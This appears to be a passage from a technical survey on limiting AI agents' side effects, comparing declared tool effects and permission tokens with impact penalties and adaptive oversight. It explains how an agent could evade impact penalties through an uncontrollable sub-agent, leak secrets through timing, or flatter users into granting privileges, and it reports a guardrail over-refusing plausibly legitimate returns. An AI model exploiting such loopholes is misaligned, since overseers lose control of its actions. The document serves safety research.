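| Hosts pass on every question from a server | 56.7% | 0% | 35.2% |
| Hosts ask unless the tool is annotated as safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Servers refuse unless a person has answered | 0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

The percentages in the first two columns are shares of pairings with destructive tools. The last column covers harmless tools that an automatic search had flagged as possibly destructive, so it doesn't show how often users would see prompts for ordinary lookups.

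A rule of asking the user before running any tool not annotated as safe nearly solves the problem of missing declarations, because a tool with no annotations triggers a prompt. The remaining 5.4% are pairings in which a destructive tool is annotated as read-only or non-destructive. Some of these may reflect honest disagreement, since the language models sometimes labelled reversible actions as destructive. But the automatic search missed most destructive tools, and including those raises the figure to at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts. The rule would also give tool authors a reason to mark their tools as safe whether or not they are, because their users would see fewer prompts.

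More prompts don't necessarily protect users better. Odersky and colleagues point out that people tire of confirmations and tend to ignore them. Adam and colleagues say a prompt helps only if the user understands what the action will do, which isn't always obvious from a shell command. Yao and colleagues measured whether a prompt would appear but didn't measure whether users would read it.

Suppose an agent makes 100 calls, 10 destructive and 90 harmless, to tools like those in the study, spread evenly across the pairings. Under current defaults, the user would see about 33 prompts. If hosts asked about everything not annotated as safe, the user would see about 84. In both cases, only about one prompt in nine would concern a destructive call. Accurate annotations on harmless tools would reduce the number of prompts without letting more destructive calls through.

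## How can declarations and penalties be combined?

Signatures and penalties make different mistakes, so a designer may want both. In the simplest combination, the signature removes every action it doesn't permit, and the agent picks the best of the rest after subtracting the penalty:

choose a from Permitted(s) to maximise U(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a)

Here s is the current state and Permitted(s) is the set of actions the signature allows, which always includes doing nothing. U is the action's *utility*, a number that measures how well the action serves the task.

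### Both at once on the shared drive

Suppose deleting a file has a utility of 10 and archiving one has a utility of 9, perhaps because archive storage costs money. The signature permits any operation on file A, the scratch data, and none on file B, which holds the keys. Relative reachability gives a penalty of 2/3 for deleting either file and 0 for archiving either. With λ set to 3, the scores are:

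| Action | Utility | Penalty | Utility − 3 × penalty | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete A | 10 | 2/3 | 8 | Yes |
| Delete B | 10 | 2/3 | 8 | No |
| Archive A | 9 | 0 | 9 | Yes |
| Archive B | 9 | 0 | 9 | No |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

With the signature alone, the agent deletes A, because deleting it scores 10 and archiving it scores 9. The keys are safe, but the agent has destroyed a file it could have archived. With the penalty alone, archiving beats deleting once λ is above 1.5, but archiving A and archiving B then tie at 9, and no value of λ breaks the tie. With both, the agent archives A.

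The declaration and the penalty each also limit the damage if the designer gets the other wrong. If λ is only 1, the agent deletes A but still can't touch the keys. If the designer confuses the two files and writes the signature for B, an agent with no penalty deletes the keys, while an agent with λ at 3 archives them, so somebody can restore them later.

On a drive with no archive, where the penalty for deleting a file is 1/2, deleting A scores 10 − λ/2. For any λ below 20, this is better than doing nothing. The signature prevents the agent from picking B.

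The designer should calculate the penalty as if the signature weren't there. An agent that may only touch A can reach three of the nine states, and deleting A leaves it with one. If the calculation includes only the states the agent is permitted to reach, the penalty drops from 2/3 to 2/9, and the agent archives the file only if λ is above 4.5. A stricter signature would therefore weaken the penalty, even though the deletion does the same damage.

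### Grading how reversible a call is

A penalty can be calculated from declarations instead of a learned model of the world. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) calculates a graded score this way. For each tool that changes something, a person declares whether another call could undo the change, and at what cost. Before the agent makes a call, the software looks for a sequence of calls that would reverse it.

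A call that another call can reverse exactly usually scores 1. The score is lower if reversing the call has a cost, such as a cancellation fee, and 0 if the call permanently uses something up or affects the outside world. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. POLAR blocks the call if it finds no complete way back or if the score is below 0.80.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task scores improved in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. On airline tasks, four models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two that had scored highest without POLAR got worse. On shop tasks, GPT-OSS-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR blocked that model's attempts to return delivered items 150 times, and customers may well have asked for those returns.

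Even the airline gains may have little to do with reversibility. In a further test, POLAR could use only exact reversals. The airline's declarations contain none, so this version refused nearly every change. It improved the score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. The benchmark also measures completed tasks instead of harm prevented, so it can't show how many of the blocked calls would have done damage.

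POLAR's cut-off is as inflexible as a signature. A designer could instead subtract λ × (1 − reversibility score) from an action's utility. With λ at 3, a return worth 10 to the customer would still go ahead, since it would score 7 and doing nothing would score 0. On the shared drive, deleting a file would also score 7, but archiving it would score 9 and be chosen instead. Anyone could still inspect the declarations behind a score, which is POLAR's main advantage.

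### Adjusting λ while the agent works

AUP, as Turner and colleagues designed it, needs a learned value for every auxiliary reward and a fixed λ. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* changes both in a method called *Calibrated Collective Oversight*. It replaces the learned values with any set of evaluators that give actions numerical scores, such as small language models or hand-written rules. If qᵢ(s, a) is the score from evaluator i and a₀ is a cautious baseline action, such as doing nothing, the penalty is

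Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

An action gets a large penalty if the evaluators' scores for it differ a lot from their scores for the baseline, whether or not the evaluators agree on what the agent should do. The agent picks the action with the highest U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a), and picks the baseline if there is a tie.

After each action, the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 (no harm) and 1, and updates λ:

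new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

The designer chooses α, the target average loss, and η, the step size. Suppose both are 0.1. A loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.01, so λ balances out when one step in ten is harmful, which matches the target.

The guarantee is that after T steps

average loss ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/T

where λ₀ is the starting value and λ̄ is a value high enough to make the agent always choose the baseline. The proof is short. Adding up the updates shows that the average loss can exceed α only if λ has risen. But λ can't rise far above λ̄, because the agent then chooses the harmless baseline and λ falls again. If λ̄ is 1, λ₀ is 0, η is 0.1 and α is 5%, the bound is 16% after 100 steps and about 5.1% after 10,000.

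This holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces, but it has several conditions:

- The numbers of possible states and actions are finite.
- The baseline action is always available and never causes a loss.
- In every state, at least one evaluator scores each other action differently from the baseline.
- λ doesn't start far above λ̄.
- The system observes each loss correctly and at once.

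The last condition can be relaxed a little, because a limited delay and random errors that average out to zero both matter less as the run goes on. But constant errors don't fade, so if the system consistently overlooks one kind of harm, the true loss can stay above the target indefinitely.

### The results on MACHIAVELLI

The experimenters tested the method on two games from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures in which players can get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated each option for its value in the game. Five evaluators, all running the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the options for harm, honesty, respect for others' autonomy, fairness and trust.

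The games have no option for doing nothing, so the baseline was the option with the fewest ethical violations. The loss counted only violations beyond that minimum, which meant that the agent lost nothing when every option was equally bad. Each result is an average over ten runs of 100 steps:

| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
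| Always the baseline | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

Violation rates stayed close to the targets in both games. A target of 15% did not reduce the reward in the first game but cut it by about a fifth in the second. In a separate coding experiment, weaker models also kept a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent close to the target violation rate.

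Sonnet also counted the violations, so the percentages depend on its judgement. It had to count them for every option to find the baseline. A designer could also use those counts to reject every option with more than the minimum number of violations and let the agent choose the most rewarding of the rest. That rule would work more like a signature, and comparing it with the adjustable penalty would show how much reward the agent gains from the violations the penalty tolerates.

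### A target is also a budget

A further test compared the adjustable penalty with AUP at a fixed λ. The agent crossed a board where wildlife was dense in summer and sparse in winter. When the two methods did harm at about the same rate, the adjustable penalty earned more reward, 70 against 62.

The adjustable agent earned more by shifting harm between the seasons. In 70-step runs, it did less harm than the fixed agent in summer (61 against 88) but more in winter (55 against 19). The experimenters consider this the right trade-off, because the winter harm was spread more thinly and the agent explored more. But λ also falls during quiet periods until the agent starts taking risks again, even when it could easily avoid them. The designer should stop λ from falling below zero, since a negative λ would reward the agent for departing from the baseline.

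A long-run target is a poor safeguard against rare catastrophes, so a designer could omit from the signature any operation that must never happen and apply the adjustable penalty to everything else.

### Declared effects as an evaluator

The method works badly if the evaluators give a harmful action only a small penalty. Let G be the most utility that any action can gain over the baseline, and m the smallest penalty on any harmful action. A penalty weight λ of G/m is then enough to rule out harm. If G is 10, this weight is 10 when m is 1, but 1,000 when m is 0.01. At 1,000, the agent may refuse most useful actions as well.

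A check of declared effects could serve as one of the evaluators, although none of the experiments used one. Suppose it assigns 0 to doing nothing, 0.1 to a write and 1 to a destructive call. The penalty adds up absolute differences, so an extra evaluator can never lower it. Every call labelled destructive would therefore have a penalty of at least 1, regardless of the other evaluators' scores.

On the shared drive, with no other evaluator, deleting a file would score 10 − λ and archiving one would score 9 − 0.1λ, so the agent would archive for any λ between about 1.1 and 90. The width of this range matters because λ keeps changing.

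The designer would still need a footprint or a language model to tell A from B, and a destructive tool with a false "write" label would get a low penalty.

### Training a model on declared effects

Declarations can also help to train the model itself. In EffectWorld, Kovalenko and Redchych attach a rule of conduct to each of their four labels:

| Effect | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|
| Pure (only computes) | Skip it if the answer is already known |
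| Read (only looks) | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write (correctable change) | Read the current state first |
| Destructive (irreversible change) | Propose it and wait for the user to agree |

A record of an agent's calls is *effect-safe* if every destructive call follows a proposal that the user confirmed, the agent reads whatever it is about to change, and the agent never repeats a write when repeating it would have a further effect. Software checks these conditions by replaying the calls against the declarations, so nobody has to label the records by hand.

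Kovalenko and Redchych trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on about 6,000 correct solutions from a simulated office and 15,000 public examples of tool use. In their tests, a task counted as a success only if the agent reached the goal, stayed effect-safe and changed nothing else:

| Tasks | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| Office tasks of familiar kinds | 52.6% | 99.2% |
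| Office tasks with new kinds of request and distracting tools | 51.7% | 81.5% |
| Online shopping, with tools the model had never seen | 74.4% | 82.6% |

In 498 familiar tasks, the untrained model deleted items or sent messages without confirmation 94 times and changed unrelated things in a tenth of the tasks. The first trained version never broke the effect-safety rules on those tasks.

The trained model's caution transferred only partly to the shopping tasks. It paid, cancelled or refunded without confirmation 24 times in 547 tasks, compared with 7 times for the untrained model. It also often changed delivery addresses without first reading the order. This is probably because training included the tools' names and descriptions but not their effect labels, so the model learned to ask before using particular tools rather than before destructive calls in general.

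Kovalenko and Redchych then put the labels into the descriptions and gave the office tools different names in a third of their own examples. Unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop fell from 24 to 19. The drop could be chance, and 19 is still well above the original 7. The same problem appeared in all four small models they tested. A host that enforced the labels would have stopped these calls whatever the model had learned.

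They also tried training on mistakes, which is closer to a penalty. Each example paired a good next step with a bad one, such as deleting something before the user had agreed. None of the three ways of training against the bad steps beat a control model that had more training on good examples. In the shop, the three methods reduced the success rate by 12 to 21 percentage points.

Part of the problem was that the model generalised too broadly. One type of mistake was making several calls when one would do. After one form of this training, success at adding several items to a shopping cart fell from 96% to 30%. One of the three methods cut unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop from 24 to 5, but the model also completed fewer tasks. Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that only the good examples improved overall success.

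### When one agent starts another

An agent can also cause harm through a second agent, or *sub-agent*. AUP measures changes in what the agent itself could achieve, so it may not count what a sub-agent can do. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) works through this problem.

Suppose AUP would heavily penalize an agent on a company network for acquiring an administrator's powers. The agent could start a sub-agent that acquires them instead. If the sub-agent obeys it, the agent can achieve much more, and AUP penalizes the gain. But if the sub-agent doesn't take orders, the agent's own abilities may hardly change, which would keep the penalty small. AUP can therefore give an agent a reason to start a sub-agent that it can't control.

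A stepwise baseline makes this easier. Once the sub-agent is running, the first agent can do nothing at every step. AUP compares each of the first agent's actions with doing nothing, so the first agent incurs no further penalty, whatever the sub-agent does. Only creating the sub-agent can incur a penalty, and the first agent may be able to design the sub-agent to keep that penalty small.

The loophole has limits. Armstrong finds that with an inaction baseline, sub-agents let an agent gain more ability than the penalty was meant to allow, but they don't let it lose ability without a penalty. If a sub-agent destroyed the keys, the first agent would still be penalized if one of the first agent's auxiliary rewards depended on them. An agent with many auxiliary rewards would also have to satisfy many constraints at once, but a capable agent has more ways to do that, and it only has to reduce the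 penalty.

Armstrong also states the problem more generally. The penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, so an agent can reduce it by restricting its own future actions. A signature also restricts those actions, which is why the penalty on the shared drive shrank when the calculation took the signature into account.

### Passing on part of an authority

Capability systems approach delegation from the other side, by limiting what a sub-agent may do. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), an agent holds a signed token that permits one action on one resource. If it passes some of that authority to a helper, the helper's token must meet five conditions:

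- It permits the same action.
- It applies to the same resource.
- It allows no more calls.
- It expires no later.
- It permits fewer further rounds of delegation.

For example, an agent might hold a token to archive file A up to five times before 6 p.m., with two rounds of delegation left. It could give a helper a token for three calls before 5 p.m., with one round of delegation left. The helper could then pass on a still smaller token, which could not be delegated further. No chain of helpers can gain permission to delete file A or do anything to file B.

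These conditions compare one token with its parent, so limiting the total across several helpers would still require a shared count, like Wei and Xiong's spending ledger.

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) puts the check in a program outside the model, which issues each sub-agent a narrower, short-lived token and verifies it before every tool call. Even an agent that an attacker fully controls can use only the permissions it was granted. In a test of four attacks, including a stolen token and a compromised sub-agent, the program blocked all four, while an ordinary setup blocked none. TACIT could do part of this before code runs. Odersky and colleagues explain that an agent could grant a sub-agent some of its capabilities and the compiler would reject any code that used more, but they haven't yet evaluated this with several agents.

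Narrowing a grant doesn't control how a helper uses the permissions it still has. *DelegateGuard* (2026) limits a helper's purpose, operations and destinations, among other things. It also proves that no monitor that ignores the content and quantity of what agents send can prevent every leak. For example, an agent with permission to send reports to an outside address can put a secret in a report.

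A penalty could cover some of this remaining harm if it counted the helpers' actions against the agent that started them. Armstrong points out that this would normally require a way to recognise a sub-agent, which is difficult because an agent might get the same result by setting a boulder rolling. Delegation tokens make this much easier in software, because each one in *AGENTCAP* records who delegated to whom. A host could use those records to add the penalties for the helpers' calls to the first agent's total, so that handing over a harmful task would incur as large a penalty as doing it. This would work only for helpers that act through tokens. If an agent persuaded another company's agent by email to do something, the host would have no token to trace.

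## Which harms escape both approaches?

As described in earlier sections, outsiders' reactions, false declarations and sub-agents can each defeat one or both methods. At least seven kinds of harm can escape both methods even when every declaration is true and the agent predicts the results of its own actions well.

Nobody seems to have published a list of these harms, so the one below is inferred from how the two methods work. The worked examples in this section are too, unless a source is named. A method misses a harm *in principle* if it can't distinguish the harmful act from a harmless one without judging what is good for people. A harm escapes only *present systems* if known techniques could catch it, though with trade-offs.

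| Kind of harm | Example | What misses it |
|---|---|---|
| The task itself | A user orders the deletion of a colleague's keys | Both methods, in principle |
| Content of a permitted message | An assistant recommends the wrong dose of a medicine | Both methods, in principle |
| Omission | An agent ignores a warning that a disk is failing | Present systems, if somebody can list the duty |
| Accumulation | A thousand agents send one request each | Present systems, but gradual drift is missed in principle |
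| Suffering that leaves abilities unchanged | A robot cleans a burn in a needlessly painful way | Both methods, in principle |
| Plain mistakes | An agent books a flight to the wrong Portland | Present systems, if the user specified the city |
| Timing | A program's running time reveals a secret | Present systems |

### When the harm is the task

Suppose a user with a grudge tells an agent to delete file B, which holds a colleague's only copy of some cryptographic keys. The task requires the deletion, so it isn't a side effect, and a signature written for this task permits it.

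The penalty doesn't prevent the deletion either, because with the figures from the previous section, deleting the file scores 8 and doing nothing scores 0. To stop the agent, the designer would have to raise λ from 3 to above 15. At that setting, the agent would also refuse to delete scratch data for a user who valued the deletion just as highly.

An agent that values harm for its own sake has a reason to cause it even if it gains no power by doing so. The case for AUP openly sets this problem aside. *Towards a new impact measure*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, includes the argument that an agent has a reason to hurt people only if this helps it achieve its own goals, with an exception for "evil" utility functions. TurnTrout (2020) makes the same exception in *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*.

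A richer signature could record who owns each file and prevent one person from authorising the deletion of another's. But it wouldn't stop someone from sending threats from their own email account. Somebody would have to judge the purpose of the request, which is a different safeguard from either method.

### Harm carried by a message

If a patient asks an assistant how much of a medicine to take and it answers 50 mg instead of 5 mg, the signature still permits the reply. Tan and colleagues explain that a model in ETAS may return any value that fits the declared format, so if that format is a number, both answers pass.

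If the agent can do the same things after giving either answer, a penalty based on its own options is also the same for both. The penalty may register the overdose if the agent's model of the world includes the patient's health. But a penalty that counts every difference from what would have happened had the agent stayed silent would also penalize advice that saved the patient's life.

Researchers call changes to what people know or believe "epistemic side effects". *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) cites two papers on them by Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, one of which, according to its title, is about how to avoid them "sometimes". *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) argues that people can disagree about whether AI systems have justified beliefs and still worry about how those systems influence what others believe.

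Tracking where information flows helps protect secrets but does not catch bad advice. TACIT can keep a password out of a message because the password is labeled from the start and keeps that label through every calculation. A wrong dose is an ordinary number whose type may show where it came from, but not whether it is right for the patient.

*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) proposes types for the epistemic status of what tools return. It criticizes systems that treat a tool's output as authoritative just because it came from a tool. With such types, a designer could let the assistant state a dose only if the figure came from a medical reference. The assistant then couldn't give answers it had worked out for itself, even good ones, but it could still quote the correct dose for the wrong illness. Asking another model to check the answer may not help much, since such evaluation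 can become "self-licensing", as *Semantic Laundering* warns.

An impact penalty can apply to some manipulation. If an agent flatters a user into making it an administrator, it gains abilities, and AUP can penalize the message if the agent predicts the user's response. But flattering the user into buying a poor insurance policy may not change the agent's own abilities, so AUP may not penalize it.

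A more general measure would limit how far an AI can steer its answers. A commenter on *Reframing Impact*, a series of posts by TurnTrout, suggested comparing the AI's plans with those people might have used without it. If p(x) is the probability of plan x with the AI and q(x) is its probability without the AI, the impact in bits is the largest value of log₂(p(x)/q(x)). An impact of one bit therefore means no plan becomes more than twice as likely.

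The same measure could apply to messages. If the limit is b bits, then for any set H of harmful messages

p(H) ≤ 2ᵇ × q(H)

Nobody has to know which messages belong to H to apply the limit. If human advisers give a dangerous answer once in 1,000 times, an AI with a one-bit limit does so at most twice in 1,000. But the same limit applies to excellent answers, so one that human advisers give once in 1,000 times also becomes at most twice as likely. The limits add up over a conversation, so ten one-bit messages could make a harmful sequence 1,024 times as likely. Even one bit can be very valuable. The commenter points out that an AI could make someone rich by ruling out the unprofitable half of a set of stock-trading policies.

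### Harm by doing nothing

Suppose the agent on the shared drive sees a warning that the disk will fail at midnight. It has permission to archive file B but does nothing, and the keys are lost.

A signature can only block requests, and the agent hasn't made any. An ETAS trace specification can't require a request either. Tan and colleagues require each specification to permit at least one sequence of requests and to be *prefix-closed*, which means that if it permits a sequence, it also permits every shorter beginning of that sequence. The shortest beginning contains no requests, so every valid specification permits doing nothing. This suits a monitor that works by stopping programs, because stopping a program can prevent a write but can't make the program archive a file.

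Under AUP, doing nothing has no penalty because it is the baseline. AUP may even discourage the agent from saving the file. At the last step before midnight, the auxiliary reward "B present" has a value of 0 if the agent does nothing and 1 if it archives the file, so archiving has an unscaled penalty of 1. Relative reachability ignores gains, so it penalizes neither choice.

Inaction is worse still when the agent already controls something dangerous, such as the self-driving car mentioned earlier. Lindner and colleagues point out that an inaction baseline measured from the start is no safer if the AI took over from a human driver at speed. A commenter on *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* gives the larger example of an asteroid-deflection system that shuts down at the critical moment.

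A richer declaration could list duties as well as permissions. Trofimov and Novikov include something similar in their model. Req(w) is the set of operations that must have taken effect for workflow w to count as properly complete. They use it to catch failures such as a payment that didn't go through, and they exclude steps the agent never planned. A designer could extend the idea to "archive B if the disk reports a fault", but somebody would have to think of each duty and its trigger.

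The equivalent for an impact penalty is to measure departures from a policy that experts know to be safe, instead of from inaction. If that policy archives files after a disk-failure warning, ignoring the warning counts as a departure. Lindner and colleagues say that designing such a policy can take a long time and isn't always feasible. They consider the problem unsolved for tasks that need continuous control.

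### Harm that adds up

Suppose a web service crashes if it receives more than 500 requests in a minute, and 1,000 agents each send it one request in the same minute. Each agent's signature permits one request. Each agent's penalty compares what happened with what would have happened if that agent alone had done nothing. Without that agent's request, the service would still have received 999 requests and crashed, so no agent is penalized for the crash.

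A baseline in which all 1,000 agents do nothing would show that the group caused the crash, but the designer would still have to divide the penalty among them. A shared counter, like Wei and Xiong's spending ledger, is simpler. It works if all the agents use the same host or their owners agree to report to one counter.

Checks for conflicts between agents don't solve this problem. They detect changes whose result depends on their order, but 1,000 requests crash the service in any order, just as the flight and hotel in the earlier trip example exceed the budget in either order.

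One agent can also do a lot of damage in small steps. If each step earns reward r and has penalty ε, the agent keeps going as long as r exceeds λε, however much damage has already built up. A cap on the total would stop it, provided the measure registers the damage.

Knowing what to count is harder when the harm is a gradual loss of control over society. TurnTrout's *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who imagines AI making the world change faster and faster, until people depend on it to get anything done and can no longer choose where they are going. No single system has to do anything dramatic for this to happen. Christiano also questions what "low impact" would mean for an AI that is supposed to help people through such changes, since the good outcomes may involve as much impact as the terrible ones.

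If so, even a perfect total across all agents wouldn't distinguish the two. *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* covers a single capable AI and explicitly excludes the risks from many people deploying similar agents.

### Suffering that changes nothing afterwards

Suppose a care robot can clean a burn in two ways. One is a minute faster but hurts far more. The patient recovers equally well from both and remembers neither. The robot's reward depends on speed, so it chooses the painful way.

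If the signature lists "clean a wound", it permits both. The penalty is also the same for both, because the robot and the patient can do the same things afterwards. Lindner and colleagues give a general formula that covers AUP and related measures:

d(s; b) = Σₓ wₓ f(Vₓ(b) − Vₓ(s))

Here Vₓ is how well the agent could achieve goal x from a given state, wₓ is the weight of that goal, and f turns differences in Vₓ into a penalty. If the pain leaves every Vₓ unchanged, the penalty is zero, however bad the pain was.

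TurnTrout's definition of a catastrophe has a similar gap. *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* defines a catastrophe for someone as an event that destroys their ability to get what they want. TurnTrout argues that this ability is fairly robust in humans, partly because people can still improve things where they are when something bad happens elsewhere.

One commenter objected that this definition depends more on the loss of control than on the amount of harm. An asteroid that killed everyone would count as a catastrophe, but it would also end torture, so an AI that wanted people to suffer could do something much worse. TurnTrout agreed that a catastrophe needn't be the worst possible outcome. Another commenter thought people care so much about extreme suffering that a past horror could outweigh much later good.

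A related disagreement appears in the comments on *Attainable Utility Theory*, another post in the series. A commenter imagined the destruction of an alien planet whose joys and sufferings exactly balanced and which nobody on Earth could have affected, and still felt that this was a big deal. TurnTrout replied that it felt like learning a new fact, without any sense of impact. The example deliberately makes the loss morally neutral, so accepting TurnTrout's answer doesn't commit anyone to ignoring the burn patient.

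An auxiliary reward that loses 1 point for every minute the patient is in pain may not fully penalize that pain, because AUP measures what the robot could do for that goal, which may differ from what it does. Suppose a treatment hurts until the robot stops it, and the robot lets it run for an hour. With one-minute steps and no further planning, starting the treatment has an unscaled penalty of 1, because the robot could stop it a minute later. Letting it continue counts as doing nothing and has no penalty. The total penalty is therefore 1 for 60 minutes of pain, whereas subtracting the pain directly from the task reward would give a penalty of 60.

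Either way, somebody has to specify that pain matters, and do the same for fear, humiliation and everything else that can hurt people without limiting what anyone can do later. This brings back the worry, also raised in *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification*, that the penalty would become redundant. A signature could require pain relief before treatment, but this too covers only the suffering its author foresaw.

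### The wrong Portland

A user in Boston asks for a flight to Portland, meaning the one in Maine, and the agent books a flight to Oregon. In TACIT's airline test, the function that searches for flights takes the destination as ordinary text, so the compiler accepts either city. If both tickets are non-refundable and cost the same, an impact penalty gives no basis for choosing between them.

Lindner and colleagues don't count many such mistakes as side effects, which they define as effects that would still occur if the agent followed the best possible policy for its reward. An agent that earns reward for booking the right city and picks the wrong one has failed to follow that policy.

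Typed tools don't make these failures rare. In the tests by Odersky and colleagues, agents using TACIT failed between 39% and 55% of the airline tasks, depending on the model. Some of those failures may have been harmless, such as a request the agent didn't complete.

If the user picks the airport from a list, the host can compare it with the booking and refuse a mismatch. ETAS already lets the host check an operation's arguments before performing it. Picking from a list is more work for the user, who may not want to fill in a form before asking for help. A penalty can't identify the right city, but it can steer the agent toward a refundable ticket, which makes the mistake cheaper.

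### Secrets in the running time

The timing leaks that TACIT doesn't cover can reveal a secret one bit at a time. For example, a program could finish quickly if a bit of the secret is 0 and slowly if it is 1. The types permit this because the function that handles the secret has no declared effects. An agent that can time its programs could recover a 128-bit key by running 128 such programs.

The leak changes no files, so a penalty based on the state of the drive is zero. AUP might count the leak as a gain in ability, but only if the agent's model includes what it could do with the key.

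The host can close this channel by holding each result until a fixed time. If it releases results at one of k possible moments, the delay reveals at most log₂ k bits per program, which is zero when k is 1. But if the host holds every result for a minute, an agent that needs 100 short programs waits 100 minutes. The host must also hide whether a program ran out of time, since that can reveal another bit. TACIT can already wrap failures in its Classified type, which would help hide them.

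### What the methods were meant to do

Defenders of impact penalties can reply that the penalties were never intended to prevent many of these harms. Matthew Barnett's *four ways an impact measure could help alignment* says that impact penalties "aren't meant to be a complete solution to alignment". They might make an AI more cautious while it is still learning what people want, keep it safer during testing, or limit an AI built for a single task. Krakovna told the AI risk podcast AXRP (2021) that research on side effects pursues "minimalistic value alignment", a general rule about what people don't want rather than a full account of their values.

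*Reframing Impact* describes the aim as stopping a powerful agent with an imperfect objective "from ruining things", whatever the objective is. In a later retrospective post, TurnTrout is "not that excited" about using impact measures to restrain advanced AI, partly because competition gives developers a reason to weaken or drop them. TurnTrout values the research more for clarifying the underlying ideas.

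A similar defence applies to signatures. TACIT is designed only to keep an agent within its permissions, and an agent that makes a booking for the wrong Portland has stayed within them.

This answer is fair for malicious requests and plain mistakes, which need other safeguards anyway, but it works less well for the burn patient. Impact penalties are supposed to make imperfect objectives safer, and rewarding a robot only for speed is one of those objectives. The extra pain is also a side effect in the original sense, because the task didn't require it.
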